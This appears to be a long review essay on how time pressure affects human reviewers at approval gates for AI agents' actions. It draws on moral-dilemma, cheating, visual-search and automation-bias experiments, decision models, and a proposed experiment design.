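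In their second paper, Baron and Goodwin (2021) concede that the model fits the data fairly well, but a model can fit well and still give wrong estimates. The estimate of I depends on people whose answers go against both norms and consequences, for example by killing the student to prevent stomach cramps. Baron and Goodwin suspect that most of these people understood the story differently from the researchers. They tried a cleaner case, in which a health provider can give everyone a screening test that saves 1,000 lives or give a random half of its members a better test that saves 1,100. Either test can be the existing plan, so they could swap which choice required action without changing the norm (treat everyone equally) or the number of lives saved. With these stories, answers that went against both principles largely disappeared.

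For an approval gate, it hardly matters whether a reviewer refuses on principle or out of passivity, because both stop the agent. The point about misunderstood stories matters more, because a deadline makes misreading more likely. Some of the lost sensitivity to consequences in the German study may come from people who cared about them as much as ever but understood them less well. At a gate, misunderstanding the consequences would lead to the same wrong decisions as caring less about them.

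### Lying and punishing in a hurry

Dilemmas are hypothetical, and nobody gains from either answer. Reviewers gain from approving because the work gets done, while the harm from a mistake may fall on others. Experiments on cheating are closer to the reviewer's situation. In a typical one, people roll a die in private and are paid more for reporting a higher number.

*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) pooled 73 studies of lying, with 12,711 participants, that compared ordinary conditions with ones that should make people rely on intuition. When the loss fell on an abstract victim, such as the research budget, intuition multiplied the odds of lying by about 1.46 (log odds ratio 0.38), enough to raise a lying rate of 50% to about 59%. When the loss fell on a concrete person, such as another participant, intuition had no detectable effect (log odds ratio −0.04). Köbis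 and colleagues suggest that people have a quick impulse to take the money and another to be kind, but feel the second only when they can picture the victim.

The data don't fully support that explanation. The difference between the two kinds of victim just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and only 16 of the studies had a concrete victim. Of all the studies, only 14 used time pressure, while 30 tired people out first. Results also varied widely. With an abstract victim, the model's range for the odds of lying in individual studies ran from less than half as high to five times as high.

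A game experiment shows more directly how a deadline affects decisions about someone else's conduct. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024), 206 people played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. Both players chose at the same moment whether to cooperate. If both did, each gained 10 cents. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 20 cents, and the cooperator lost 10. The participant then saw the result and could spend up to 5 cents to punish the partner, who lost ten times the amount spent. The partners were computer programs, which participants learned only afterwards. Half the participants had five seconds for each choice, with a countdown. The others had no time limit and were told to think carefully.

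Time pressure had no significant effect on cooperation, but it did change punishment. Hurried people were less likely to engage in what the researchers call moral punishment, where a cooperator punishes a partner for defecting. They were more likely to defect and then punish a partner who had cooperated. The largest change was an increase in punishment unrelated to what either player had done. All of these effects were small, but the deadline was also mild. The typical punishment decision took 2.4 seconds with the deadline and 3.5 seconds without it.

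Under time pressure, punishment depended less on the partner's behaviour. It did not fall across the board, as it should have if hurry made people passive, since leaving the partner alone cost nothing. This agrees with the German dilemma study and is the best evidence here that a deadline makes people less discriminating without moving them clearly towards yes or no. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, a distracting task used in place of the deadline also reduced moral punishment and increased indiscriminate punishment, so mental load did not make people passive in that game either.

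Forcing people to wait didn't simply reverse the effects of time pressure. In a second experiment with 508 people, a 30-second pause with instructions to deliberate increased moral punishment, but it didn't reduce indiscriminate punishment, and it led more defectors to punish other defectors. What people think about during a pause also matters. In a third experiment, people who spent the pause thinking about their own interests did less moral punishment than people who spent it thinking about fairness. Ng and colleagues similarly found that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms in dilemmas, however long they took.

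### Which answer at a gate counts as doing nothing?

No one in these experiments was approving an AI agent's actions, so what follows about approval gates is inference. The biggest uncertainty is whether reviewers experience approving as taking an action.

On one view, approving is plainly an act, because the agent has stopped and won't continue until the reviewer allows it. The reviewer can't claim afterwards to have merely stood by. If so, a preference for inaction would lead to refusals. Research on moral dilemmas gives some reason to expect that preference to be stronger at an approval gate than in most experiments, because Gawronski and Ng found that people are more reluctant to act when asked "would you do this?" than when asked "is this acceptable?"

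But the agent chose the command and will run it, so a reviewer who thinks of the task as the agent's work may see refusing, rather than approving, as the intervention. Baron and Goodwin discuss a similar version of the trolley problem, in which someone else is about to throw the switch and a bystander can stop them or do nothing. Here the preference for inaction favours letting the other person go ahead. Baron and Goodwin's remark about the colleague who may have known something also applies, because a hurried programmer who doesn't recognise a command could easily assume that the agent has a good reason for it.

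Refusing also takes effort, since the reviewer may have to explain the problem or find another way to do the job. *Are actions better than inactions?* (Sunderrajan and Albarracín, 2021) cites several earlier studies in which people chose inaction when acting was costly. If refusing takes more effort than approving, the same tendency favours approval. Hurry therefore seems more likely to favour approval when a programmer is on the fortieth request of the day, and refusal when an agent asks a manager once a week to release a payment.

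The default complicates this further. Gawronski and Ng distinguish a preference for inaction from inertia, the tendency to leave the current course of events alone. The two usually coincide, but when something is already under way, such as an agent's long task, inertia favours letting it continue, even if it is harmful. A gate can also have a literal default, such as what happens when time runs out or which button the Enter key presses. If hurried reviewers tend to follow the default, the same people will look cautious at a gate that defaults to refusal and reckless at one that defaults to approval.

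An approval request may not show who stands to lose from the action. For example, a request to delete a group of branches doesn't show that a colleague has spent a week on one of them. In the cheating studies, intuition made people more selfish when the victim was abstract, as this colleague is to the reviewer. The comparison is limited because careless reviewers, unlike liars, usually don't realize they are doing anything wrong. It applies best to reviewers who suspect a problem but approve anyway to get on with their work.

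The reviewer's uncertainty about what a command will do probably matters at least as much as time pressure. In four experiments in Britain, changing "will" to "might" in the stories made people less sensitive to consequences but did not reliably change their sensitivity to norms or their preference for inaction. Time pressure had the same effect in the German study, so hurry and uncertainty may each lead a reviewer to give the stakes too little weight. Nobody seems to have tested whether the two effects add together.

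### An experiment that could decide

A fairly simple experiment could settle most of this. Programmers would review a simulated agent's commands, most of them ordinary and some of them seeded test items (harmless imitations of dangerous commands). Some participants would have ten seconds per request and others as long as they liked. Half of each group would see prompts with "refuse" already selected, and the other half would see "approve" selected, so pressing Enter would always confirm the default. As in Baron and Goodwin's screening example, the default would change while the commands and their consequences stayed the same.

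The possible explanations predict different results:

- If hurry makes people lean on the default, hurried reviewers will refuse more of everything when "refuse" is selected and approve more of everything when "approve" is.
- If approving feels like an act and hurry makes people passive, refusals will rise under both defaults.
- If approving feels like standing by and hurry makes people passive, approvals will rise under both.
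- If hurry mainly makes people less discriminating, sensitivity (d′) will fall under both defaults, whatever happens to the total number of refusals.

The experiment would need about 135 decisions on seeded dangerous-looking commands in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 65%. It would need more if each person made several of the decisions, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

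Two additions would be worthwhile. First, some hurried participants would read the command and correctly state its effect before the clock started, which would separate poor understanding from poor judgment. Second, half of the prompts would name the colleague whose work the command would delete. If the name raised the catch rate mainly among hurried reviewers, the pattern from the cheating studies would extend to approval gates, and designers could use it by adding one line to the prompt.

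## Why do hurried judgments go wrong?

In the German dilemma study and the punishment game, people in a hurry became less discriminating. One reason comes from the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices between two answers. In this model, a person gathers evidence, some of it noise, a little at a time and answers once the running total favours one side strongly enough. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) traces the idea to a statistical test from the Second World War. In a typical experiment, people see a screen of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and judge which way the group is heading. A glance can easily mislead them, but the noise averages out over a second or two.

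### The price of speed

Suppose a reviewer has no idea beforehand whether a proposal is safe. The running total, x, starts at zero. Signs of safety push it up and signs of harm push it down. The reviewer approves if x reaches a and refuses if it reaches −a. The outcome depends on three quantities:

- v, the drift, is how fast x moves on average towards the correct answer. Clear evidence means a high v.
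- s is the size of the noise that jolts x up and down along the way.
- a is the bound, or how much evidence the reviewer demands before answering.

The model then gives

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

where tanh is a curve that climbs from 0 towards 1.

If v = 0.5 and s = 1, a reviewer with a bound of 1 is right 73% of the time and needs 0.9 time units on average. Raising the bound to 3 increases accuracy to 95% but also increases the average time to 5.4 units. A time unit might be a second for a short command and a minute for a long script. People in a hurry lower the bound and make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off.

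If a gate has a strict deadline, the clock ends the process instead. The reviewer has to answer at time T with whichever side is ahead, and accuracy becomes

accuracy = Φ(v√T/s)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With the same v and s, accuracy is 69% after one time unit, 84% after four and 98% after sixteen. Sensitivity (d′) works out as 2v√T/s, so it grows with the square root of the time. The hurried reviewer in the opening section whose sensitivity was 1.0 instead of 2.1 would have lost a little over three-quarters of their time.

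Fixed review times are also inefficient. A reviewer who spends 5.4 units of time on every proposal is right 88% of the time, whereas one who averages 5.4 but stops when the evidence is strong enough is right 95% of the time. The self-paced reviewer finishes early when the evidence is one-sided and has more time for proposals where it is mixed. Bogacz and colleagues show that no other procedure reaches the same accuracy faster on average.

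Hurrying can look sensible when there is a queue. Bogacz and colleagues also derive the bound that produces the most correct answers per unit of time. If ten time units pass between one decision and the start of the next, the best bound in this example is 1.5, and the reviewer is right 82% of the time. If only one unit passes, the best bound drops to 0.24 and accuracy to 56%, barely better than chance. Someone with several agents waiting is close to the second case. But the formula treats a wrong answer only as a missed reward, so it is unsuitable when a wrong answer deletes a colleague's work.

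### Starting from "probably safe"

Reviewers rarely start at x = 0, because they know that most proposals are harmless. Suppose 97 of every 100 are safe. The odds of safety are then 97 to 3, and their natural logarithm, the log odds, is about 3.5. With the values of v and s used here, one unit of x equals one unit of log odds, so x starts at about 3.5. A reviewer with a bound of 3 decides once they are 95% sure, but this reviewer is 97% sure at the start and so approves without reading the proposal.

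If both errors are equally bad, this is the right policy. A reviewer following it makes three mistakes in a hundred, while one who ignored the odds and examined everything up to bound 3 would make about five. But the policy is a very bad one if a missed harm is far worse than a needless refusal. If it is 100 times as bad, the reviewer should approve only when more than 99% sure that the action is safe, which is a log odds of ln(100), or 4.6. Both bounds should therefore move up until they lie on either side of 4.6. The reviewer then needs a lot of reassurance to approve an action but little suspicion to refuse it.

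The table shows the model's predictions for five reviewers who all start at 3.5. Unhurried reviewers set their bounds three units on either side of the point where approving becomes worthwhile, hurried reviewers set them two units away, and very hurried reviewers set them one unit away.

| Cost of a missed harm, in needless refusals | Pace | Refuses at | Approves at | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Mean time |
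|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unhurried | −3 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 100 | Unhurried | 1.6 | 7.6 | 99% | 15% | 6.3 |
| 100 | Hurried | 2.6 | 6.6 | 97% | 41% | 3.0 |
| 100 | Very hurried | 3.6 | 5.6 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | Very hurried | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Under moderate hurry, a reviewer who takes harm seriously still catches about as many harmful actions, but refuses nearly three times as many harmless ones. Under extreme hurry, reviewers don't look at the actions at all, and whether they refuse or approve everything depends only on how bad they think a missed harm would be. This may partly explain why experiments find no general shift towards approval or refusal.

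Real reviewers probably set their bounds too low. Bogacz and colleagues describe work by Maddox and Bohil, who found that people compromise between earning the most and being right most often, even when told to earn the most. At a gate where harm is rare, approving everything is the way to be right most often, so this compromise would favour approval. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) also gives some support for the shifted starting point, reporting that people begin closer to the verdict "harmless" when dangerous objects are rare.

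### Slow answers are not always second thoughts

In the dual-process account, a slow answer suggests that the person has used deliberate thinking to correct a quick intuition. The drift-diffusion model has only one process, which takes longer when the evidence is weak or evenly balanced.

Jonathan Baron, whose criticism of the CNI model appeared in the last section, tested the correction idea with Burcu Gürçay in a 2017 meta-analysis of 26 data sets on moral judgment. To allow for people's tendency to take longer over unusual answers, they gave each person a score A for their leaning towards consequentialist answers, and each dilemma a score D for how strongly it discourages them. The chance of a consequentialist answer is then

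1 / (1 + exp(−(A − D)))

When A equals D, the two answers are equally likely, so rarity can't make one of them slower. If consequentialist answers came from a slow correction, they should still take longer at this point. On average, they took the same time as the other answers in all three kinds of moral question in the data. People who leaned towards consequentialist answers were slower overall, which Baron and Gürçay had not expected, but a drift-diffusion model could also reproduce the main features of that result. These findings count against a sequence in which people first reach an intuitive answer and sometimes overrule it after deliberating, but they don't rule out two systems that run side by side.

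An experiment on non-moral choices supports the same conclusion. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive, process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people choose between two stocks 60 times, using the predictions of four experts with known track records. The half told to decide quickly and intuitively took 5.6 seconds on average and got 87% right, while the half told to reflect took 9.2 seconds and got 91% right. The same type of model, in which people fit all the evidence together into one coherent picture, best described most people in both groups. Both groups were also slower when the experts' predictions conflicted.

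Forst and Glöckner doubt that a lower bound explains the difference between the groups, because it should also have made the quick group less confident, and that group was no less confident. So researchers still disagree about what the single process is. Under either theory, an approval in a log may be slow only because the evidence was mixed, or fast only because it was clear.

### What a hurried reviewer leaves out

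The stock-pickers had all the facts in a small table, so hurry could only affect how they weighed those facts. A reviewer of commands has to find the evidence before weighing it, so hurry can also affect what they find.

Reading an approval request uses up time the reviewer needs for judging it. The drift-diffusion model adds a fixed time for taking in the question and pressing the key to the time spent deciding. When people judge which way dots are moving, that fixed time is a fraction of a second, but reading a 40-word approval request at an ordinary pace takes about ten seconds. A 12-second limit then leaves about two seconds to weigh the evidence, and an 11-second limit leaves about one. With less than ten seconds, the reviewer decides about a command they have only partly read.

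Time pressure also discourages reviewers from looking things up. In the branch example from the opening section, the reviewer had to check a list to learn what the command would delete. Without that check, the drift is close to zero for the question that matters most. Bogacz and colleagues show that when the drift is exactly zero, the best policy is to guess at once, because looking longer adds no information. A reviewer who has no time to check the list therefore gains little from reading the prompt for another five seconds.

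Hurried reviewers may also overlook alternatives. The approval prompt offers only a yes or a no, but the best response to "delete these branches" may be to have the agent list them first, or delete only the local copies. Reviewers have to think of these options themselves, and in a hurry they may compare the proposal only with the nuisance of refusing it. This is an inference from what the task requires, since none of the experiments described so far measured it.

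People under time pressure also change how they decide. In experiments that John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson published in 1988, people under moderate pressure mostly worked faster and skipped some of the information. Under severe pressure, they also switched to comparing the options one feature at a time instead of judging each option as a whole.

In one of Forst and Glöckner's stock problems, two shortcuts lead to different choices. Two experts have each been right 87 times out of 100, a third 76 times and a fourth 60 times. The first expert likes both stocks, the second likes only stock A, and the other two like only stock B. Someone who follows the best expert with a preference ("take-the-best") chooses A. Someone who counts favourable predictions chooses B, by three to two. If the experts are weighted by how far they beat chance, the first expert adds equally to both stocks,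 and the others give 37 points to A and 26 + 10 = 36 to B. A is therefore very slightly better, and take-the-best leads to it with much less work.

Only 13% of the people in this experiment seemed to use either of the two simple shortcuts, and the instruction to be quick made no significant difference. But Forst and Glöckner set no deadline, and participants had nothing to look up, so reviewers at a real approval gate may use shortcuts more. A reviewer's version of take-the-best might be to refuse anything that contains a delete command and approve the rest. This works well when one feature is enough to reveal the danger, but it can miss dangers that come from a combination of features, such as an ordinary-looking upload whose file contains a password.

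### Rare harm is easy to miss

People tend to miss things that rarely appear, even when they are looking for them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people in that study missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for lines, letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of cancer.

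Expertise and care offer limited protection against mistakes. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, mammography specialists missed 30% of breast cancers when the images came up in their normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from about 200 million searches in a mobile game about airport screening. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. An agent that proposes something harmful once in a hundred actions may propose deleting a shared branch only once in several thousand, and its reviewer may never have seen an example.

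A change in threshold explains much of the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one (g = −1.80), but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, hardly differed (g = 0.13, confidence interval includes zero). The largest shifts in threshold came from small studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average. But the direction is very consistent, and the drift-diffusion model predicts it when x starts near "safe".

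The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Reviewers at approval gates seldom get such clear feedback, although a long run of approvals with no visible damage may have the same effect. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite when targets were rare and began to count borderline cases as targets. The size of the effect in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to its size at an approval gate.

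People may miss rare targets because their minds wander rather than because their thresholds shift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a T among Ls on 1,420 screens. After one in four screens, they reported whether they had been thinking about something else. Their minds wandered more when targets were rare, at least on screens that contained one, and people whose minds wandered missed more targets. In most of the statistical comparisons, target rarity added little to a model that already included mind wandering.

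Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect, because the winning models' margins were small. Their participants also received no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found weaker threshold shifts without feedback. Mind wandering could matter more there than in experiments where people learn the result every time.

### Which of these faults does more time repair?

Extra time helps most with incomplete reading, skipped checks and noisy evidence, as long as the reviewer spends it on the proposal. It can also let people correct mistaken keypresses. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), people who seldom saw a target got into a habit of quickly answering "absent", and often realized just after pressing the key that they had made a mistake. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these errors. Giving reviewers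 a few seconds to take back an approval should help them catch similar errors. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that people searching simulated baggage still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

When people miss a plainly visible target, the miss is sometimes close to random. *Errors in visual search* (2024) concludes that probably only more time and attention will reduce these misses. If two looks were fully independent, a second look would cut a 30% miss rate to 9%. People miss faint targets more systematically, so a second look helps less and drawing attention to the target helps more. At an approval gate, this would mean highlighting the name of the shared server in the command.

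Extra time does much less to correct errors caused by expectations. A reviewer whose expectations already put them past the approval bound decides before using any of it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 to reduce the low-prevalence effect. One attempt forced people to answer more slowly, but this did not increase detection. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, and it also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target without seeing any better.

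Some evidence favors forced delays. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which delaying people's answers reduced the threshold shift. In their own analysis, time limits did not significantly affect the shift, but tasks with strict limits also tend to have simpler images, which could hide an effect. Searchers tend to stop early when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they then look directly at fewer objects, so a delay might help if it gets them to look at the rest.

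A longer time limit also doesn't bring back attention that has drifted, whether from boredom or from seeing hundreds of similar prompts. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to answer correctly that no target was there. Some of a reviewer's slowest approvals may therefore be among those they gave with the least attention.

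## How do people use an AI's advice when time is short?

In most of the experiments so far, people answered questions alone. At an approval gate, a person responds to something a machine has already proposed. The closest laboratory equivalent is an experiment in which an automated aid recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. The main danger is overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice.

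The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, but people sometimes make the same mistake without seeing the advice. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, had people predict whether students would pass a class, some with a model's predictions and some without. Where the model was confident and wrong, people who never saw its prediction gave the same wrong answer about 70% of the time, so its advice can't explain those mistakes.

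A stricter measure starts from the person's own answer and counts the cases where bad advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist thinks 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, they have moved halfway towards the AI's estimate. The weight they gave its advice is therefore 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. A high weight is a problem only when the advice is bad.

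### Alien patients and two clocks

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), online participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One rule might call for tranquilizers if the alien had a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Low blood pressure wasn't on the symptom list, so the participant had to work it out from another rule. The best medicine earned a full point, and one that fitted fewer symptoms earned half a point.

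The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it scored 70%. It also named the symptom that participants had to work out, which made its advice fairly easy to check. One group saw the advice together with the puzzle. Another group answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mixture, including some puzzles with no advice, and a fourth never got advice.

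The main experiment had 316 participants, who each worked for 20 minutes. Half the participants had two on-screen clocks. One counted down the session, and the other counted down 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange near the end and then red. Participants could continue past zero, when the clock showed negative numbers. People who answered before seeing the advice got another 20 seconds to reconsider.

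| When the advice appeared | Accuracy, no clocks | Accuracy, clocks | Seconds per alien, no clocks | Seconds per alien, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| With the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| After the person's own answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mixture | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

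In the table, overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted. Without clocks, the three groups that received advice did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or overreliance. With clocks, people who saw the advice straight away were significantly faster than the other two groups and overrelied significantly more. Their overreliance also rose significantly, from 41% without clocks to 59% with them.

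Accuracy fell by only three points, even though hurried people accepted more of the flawed advice. Some of that advice still earned half a point, and hurried people probably accepted more good advice too. But they also got through more aliens in the same time. Someone who spends 76 seconds on each alien sees about 47 an hour, gets flawed advice on 19 of them, and accepts it for about 8. At 41 seconds per alien, the same calculation gives about 21 flawed recommendations accepted an hour.

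An earlier experiment with 159 people found a smaller rise, from 51% to 56%, which could easily be chance. The clock switched on and off every five minutes, and people who had worked against it kept up much the same pace after it disappeared, which made the timed and untimed periods harder to compare. If reviewers behave the same way, a rushed morning might affect how they review in a quiet afternoon, although nobody in this experiment worked for more than 20 minutes.

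Overreliance was fairly stable within a person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a half that overrelied more and a half that overrelied less. In the main experiment, the half a person fell into during the first ten minutes predicted which half they fell into during the last ten, with or without clocks. In the earlier experiment, the first five minutes predicted the rest only for people who had started with the clocks on. Personality questionnaires predicted very little. The half that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice, while the other half didn't clearly beat both. This is partly because accepting bad advice automatically lowers the score, but the pattern mostly held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

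### Which part of the decision is short of time?

Rastogi and colleagues varied the time more finely. After some practice, 47 people predicted the results of 36 students while seeing a model's prediction for each one. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early. In eight cases the researchers had secretly reversed the model's correct prediction. People rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The trend only just reached statistical significance.

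Rastogi and colleagues explain the result by anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives. Moving away from the anchor takes effort, so people with little time stop too soon. But the researchers had told participants that the model was 85% accurate, when only 58% of the predictions they saw in the test were right. Suppose a student's record favours "fail" by 4 to 1 and the model predicts "pass". For someone who believes the 85% figure, the prediction favours "pass" by 0.85/0.15, or 5.7 to 1. The combined odds are then 5.7/4, or 1.4 to 1 for "pass", so accepting the advice is reasonable. With the true figure of 58%, the combined odds would be nearly 3 to 1 for "fail". Some of the apparent anchoring may therefore have been a reasonable response to the wrong accuracy figure participants were given.

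A second experiment, with 479 people, tested giving people 25 seconds for cases where the model was unsure and 10 seconds for the rest. This alone barely improved accuracy when the model was unsure and wrong. People got 37.5% of those cases right, compared with 36.4% for a group that always had about 18 seconds. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when people also saw a label with the model's confidence. People who had 25 seconds and no advice got 61.8% right. The label and the extra time together closed about 7 points of the roughly 25-point gap between that group and the group with advice and 18 seconds.

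The timing of the shortage also matters. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a problem before their first answer from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of the first period depended on the task. With more time in the second, people were more likely to follow the AI, although they generally kept their first answers. This seems to contradict the alien experiment, but perhaps people in a hurry stick with the first answer they have, which is the AI's if they see its advice first and their own if they have already answered.

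Having little time at the start can still weaken a person's own answer. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Once the photos disappeared, people judged whether both showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's decision and answered again. Participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help raised accuracy most after the two-second look. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the result wasn't statistically significant.

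### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Time pressure might increase this bias because checking a recommendation takes longer than accepting it.

Suppose an AI's advice is right 95% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and each error takes ten minutes to repair. An average check then saves

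0.05 × 0.8 × 600 seconds = 24 seconds

A check is worth doing if it takes 15 seconds but not if it takes 30. If a queue of waiting work makes every second count double, even the 15-second check isn't worth doing, and skipping it is reasonable rather than lazy. But if an error would destroy a day's work (eight hours), a check is worth up to 19 minutes, and a reviewer who sees a queue waiting may not notice that this check matters more.

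The drift-diffusion model also implies that the more someone trusts the advice beforehand, the less time pressure it takes for them to accept it without looking at any evidence.

People seem to look less when time is short. In Rieger and Manzey (2022), *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, participants searched simulated medical images for target letters, and the researchers tracked their mouse movements to measure how much they inspected. Participants inspected less under time pressure and also when they had a reliable aid.

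*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft) uses the task closest to an approval gate. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. Making the automation more transparent helped in general but didn't remove the harm from time pressure. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), which describes this study, adds that the hurried participants detected fewer of the automation's errors.

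In an experiment by Salatino and colleagues, 36 Belgian military cadets and officers had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether a drone should attack, with and without an AI's recommendation. Only the type of scenario significantly affected how often they attacked. Their sense of responsibility, which they rated from −100 to 100, fell from an average of 75 without the AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with 4. These are small drops in a self-rating, but feeling less responsible would make it easier to skip a check that benefits someone else.

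Experts also rely more on an AI's advice when time is short. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI system that was badly wrong on some of the images. Half the estimates had a ten-second countdown. The experts' average reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. More experienced experts relied on it less.

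That measure treats any change from the first estimate as a response to the AI, even one in the wrong direction, and estimates will drift over two weeks anyway. In a separate regression that accounts for direction, the AI's number also had more weight with the countdown (0.48) than without it (0.41). People changed a right answer to a wrong one in 19 of 280 judgments (7%) both with and without the countdown. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition, that difference is only suggestive.

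Programmers also seem to hand more work to current AI tools when they are in a hurry. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a small web application with any AI tools. A language model then estimated how many steps each person's work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of those steps that using AI saved, so a session that took 11 steps instead of 20 scores (20 − 11)/20, or 0.45. The average score was 0.45 for the one-hour group and 0.31 for the four-hour group. The one-hour group reused the AI's output directly in 26% of their labelled interactions with it, compared with 12% for the four-hour group, and rejected it in 16%, compared with 23%.

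This evidence is somewhat circular, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that hurry increases reliance and used the difference to show that their score works. They also didn't test whether the reused output was wrong, so the result is evidence of reliance but not necessarily of overreliance. The two groups reported practically the same mental load, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to monitor reviewers by asking them how they feel.

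### When giving in to the machine is the right choice

Hurry makes people less accurate but doesn't affect an AI that has already finished its work, so the case for relying on the AI gets stronger as time gets shorter. In the alien experiment, advice shown with the puzzle raised accuracy by 11 points without time pressure and by 23 points with it. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, a 2013 conference paper, describes an earlier study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people followed it and did at least as well as the aid. The 2013 paper itself found less benefit when the target was easy to find, presumably because people needed the aid less.

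However, in experiments by Rieger and Manzey and by Hua and colleagues, people working with an aid always did worse than the aid alone, no matter how much time they had.

An invented example shows what is at stake. An AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. A reviewer overturns a share c of the 100 wrong ones and, by mistake, a share f of the 900 right ones. If every overturned error ends in the right answer, review beats accepting everything when

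100c > 900f

In other words, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one.

| Reviewer | Wrong advice overturned, of 100 | Right advice overturned, of 900 | Right in the end, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Unhurried | 80 | 45 | 935 |
| Hurried | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| Hurried, overturns only when sure | 20 | 9 | 911 |

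By this count, the typical reviewer in a hurry does more harm than good. The best policy when time is short is to defer to the AI almost always, and that policy lets through 80 of the AI's 100 errors.

The best policy depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed error does as much harm as k needless reversals, accepting everything does 100k units of harm and ordinary hurried review does 50k + 90, which is less when k is above 1.8. When k is above 2.7, ordinary hurried review also does less harm than overturning only when sure (80k + 9). Deference is a good policy for guessing which medicine suits an alien, where all mistakes do about the same harm, but a poor one where a needless refusal wastes a minute and a missed error destroys a database.

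People are also more likely to miss some AI errors than others. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people working alone got 62% of cases right where the model was wrong and unsure, but only 30% where it was wrong and confident. Human review mostly removes mistakes that people can recognize. People would have made most of the AI's confident errors themselves, so slower review would probably not have caught many of them.

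### From taking advice to approving an action

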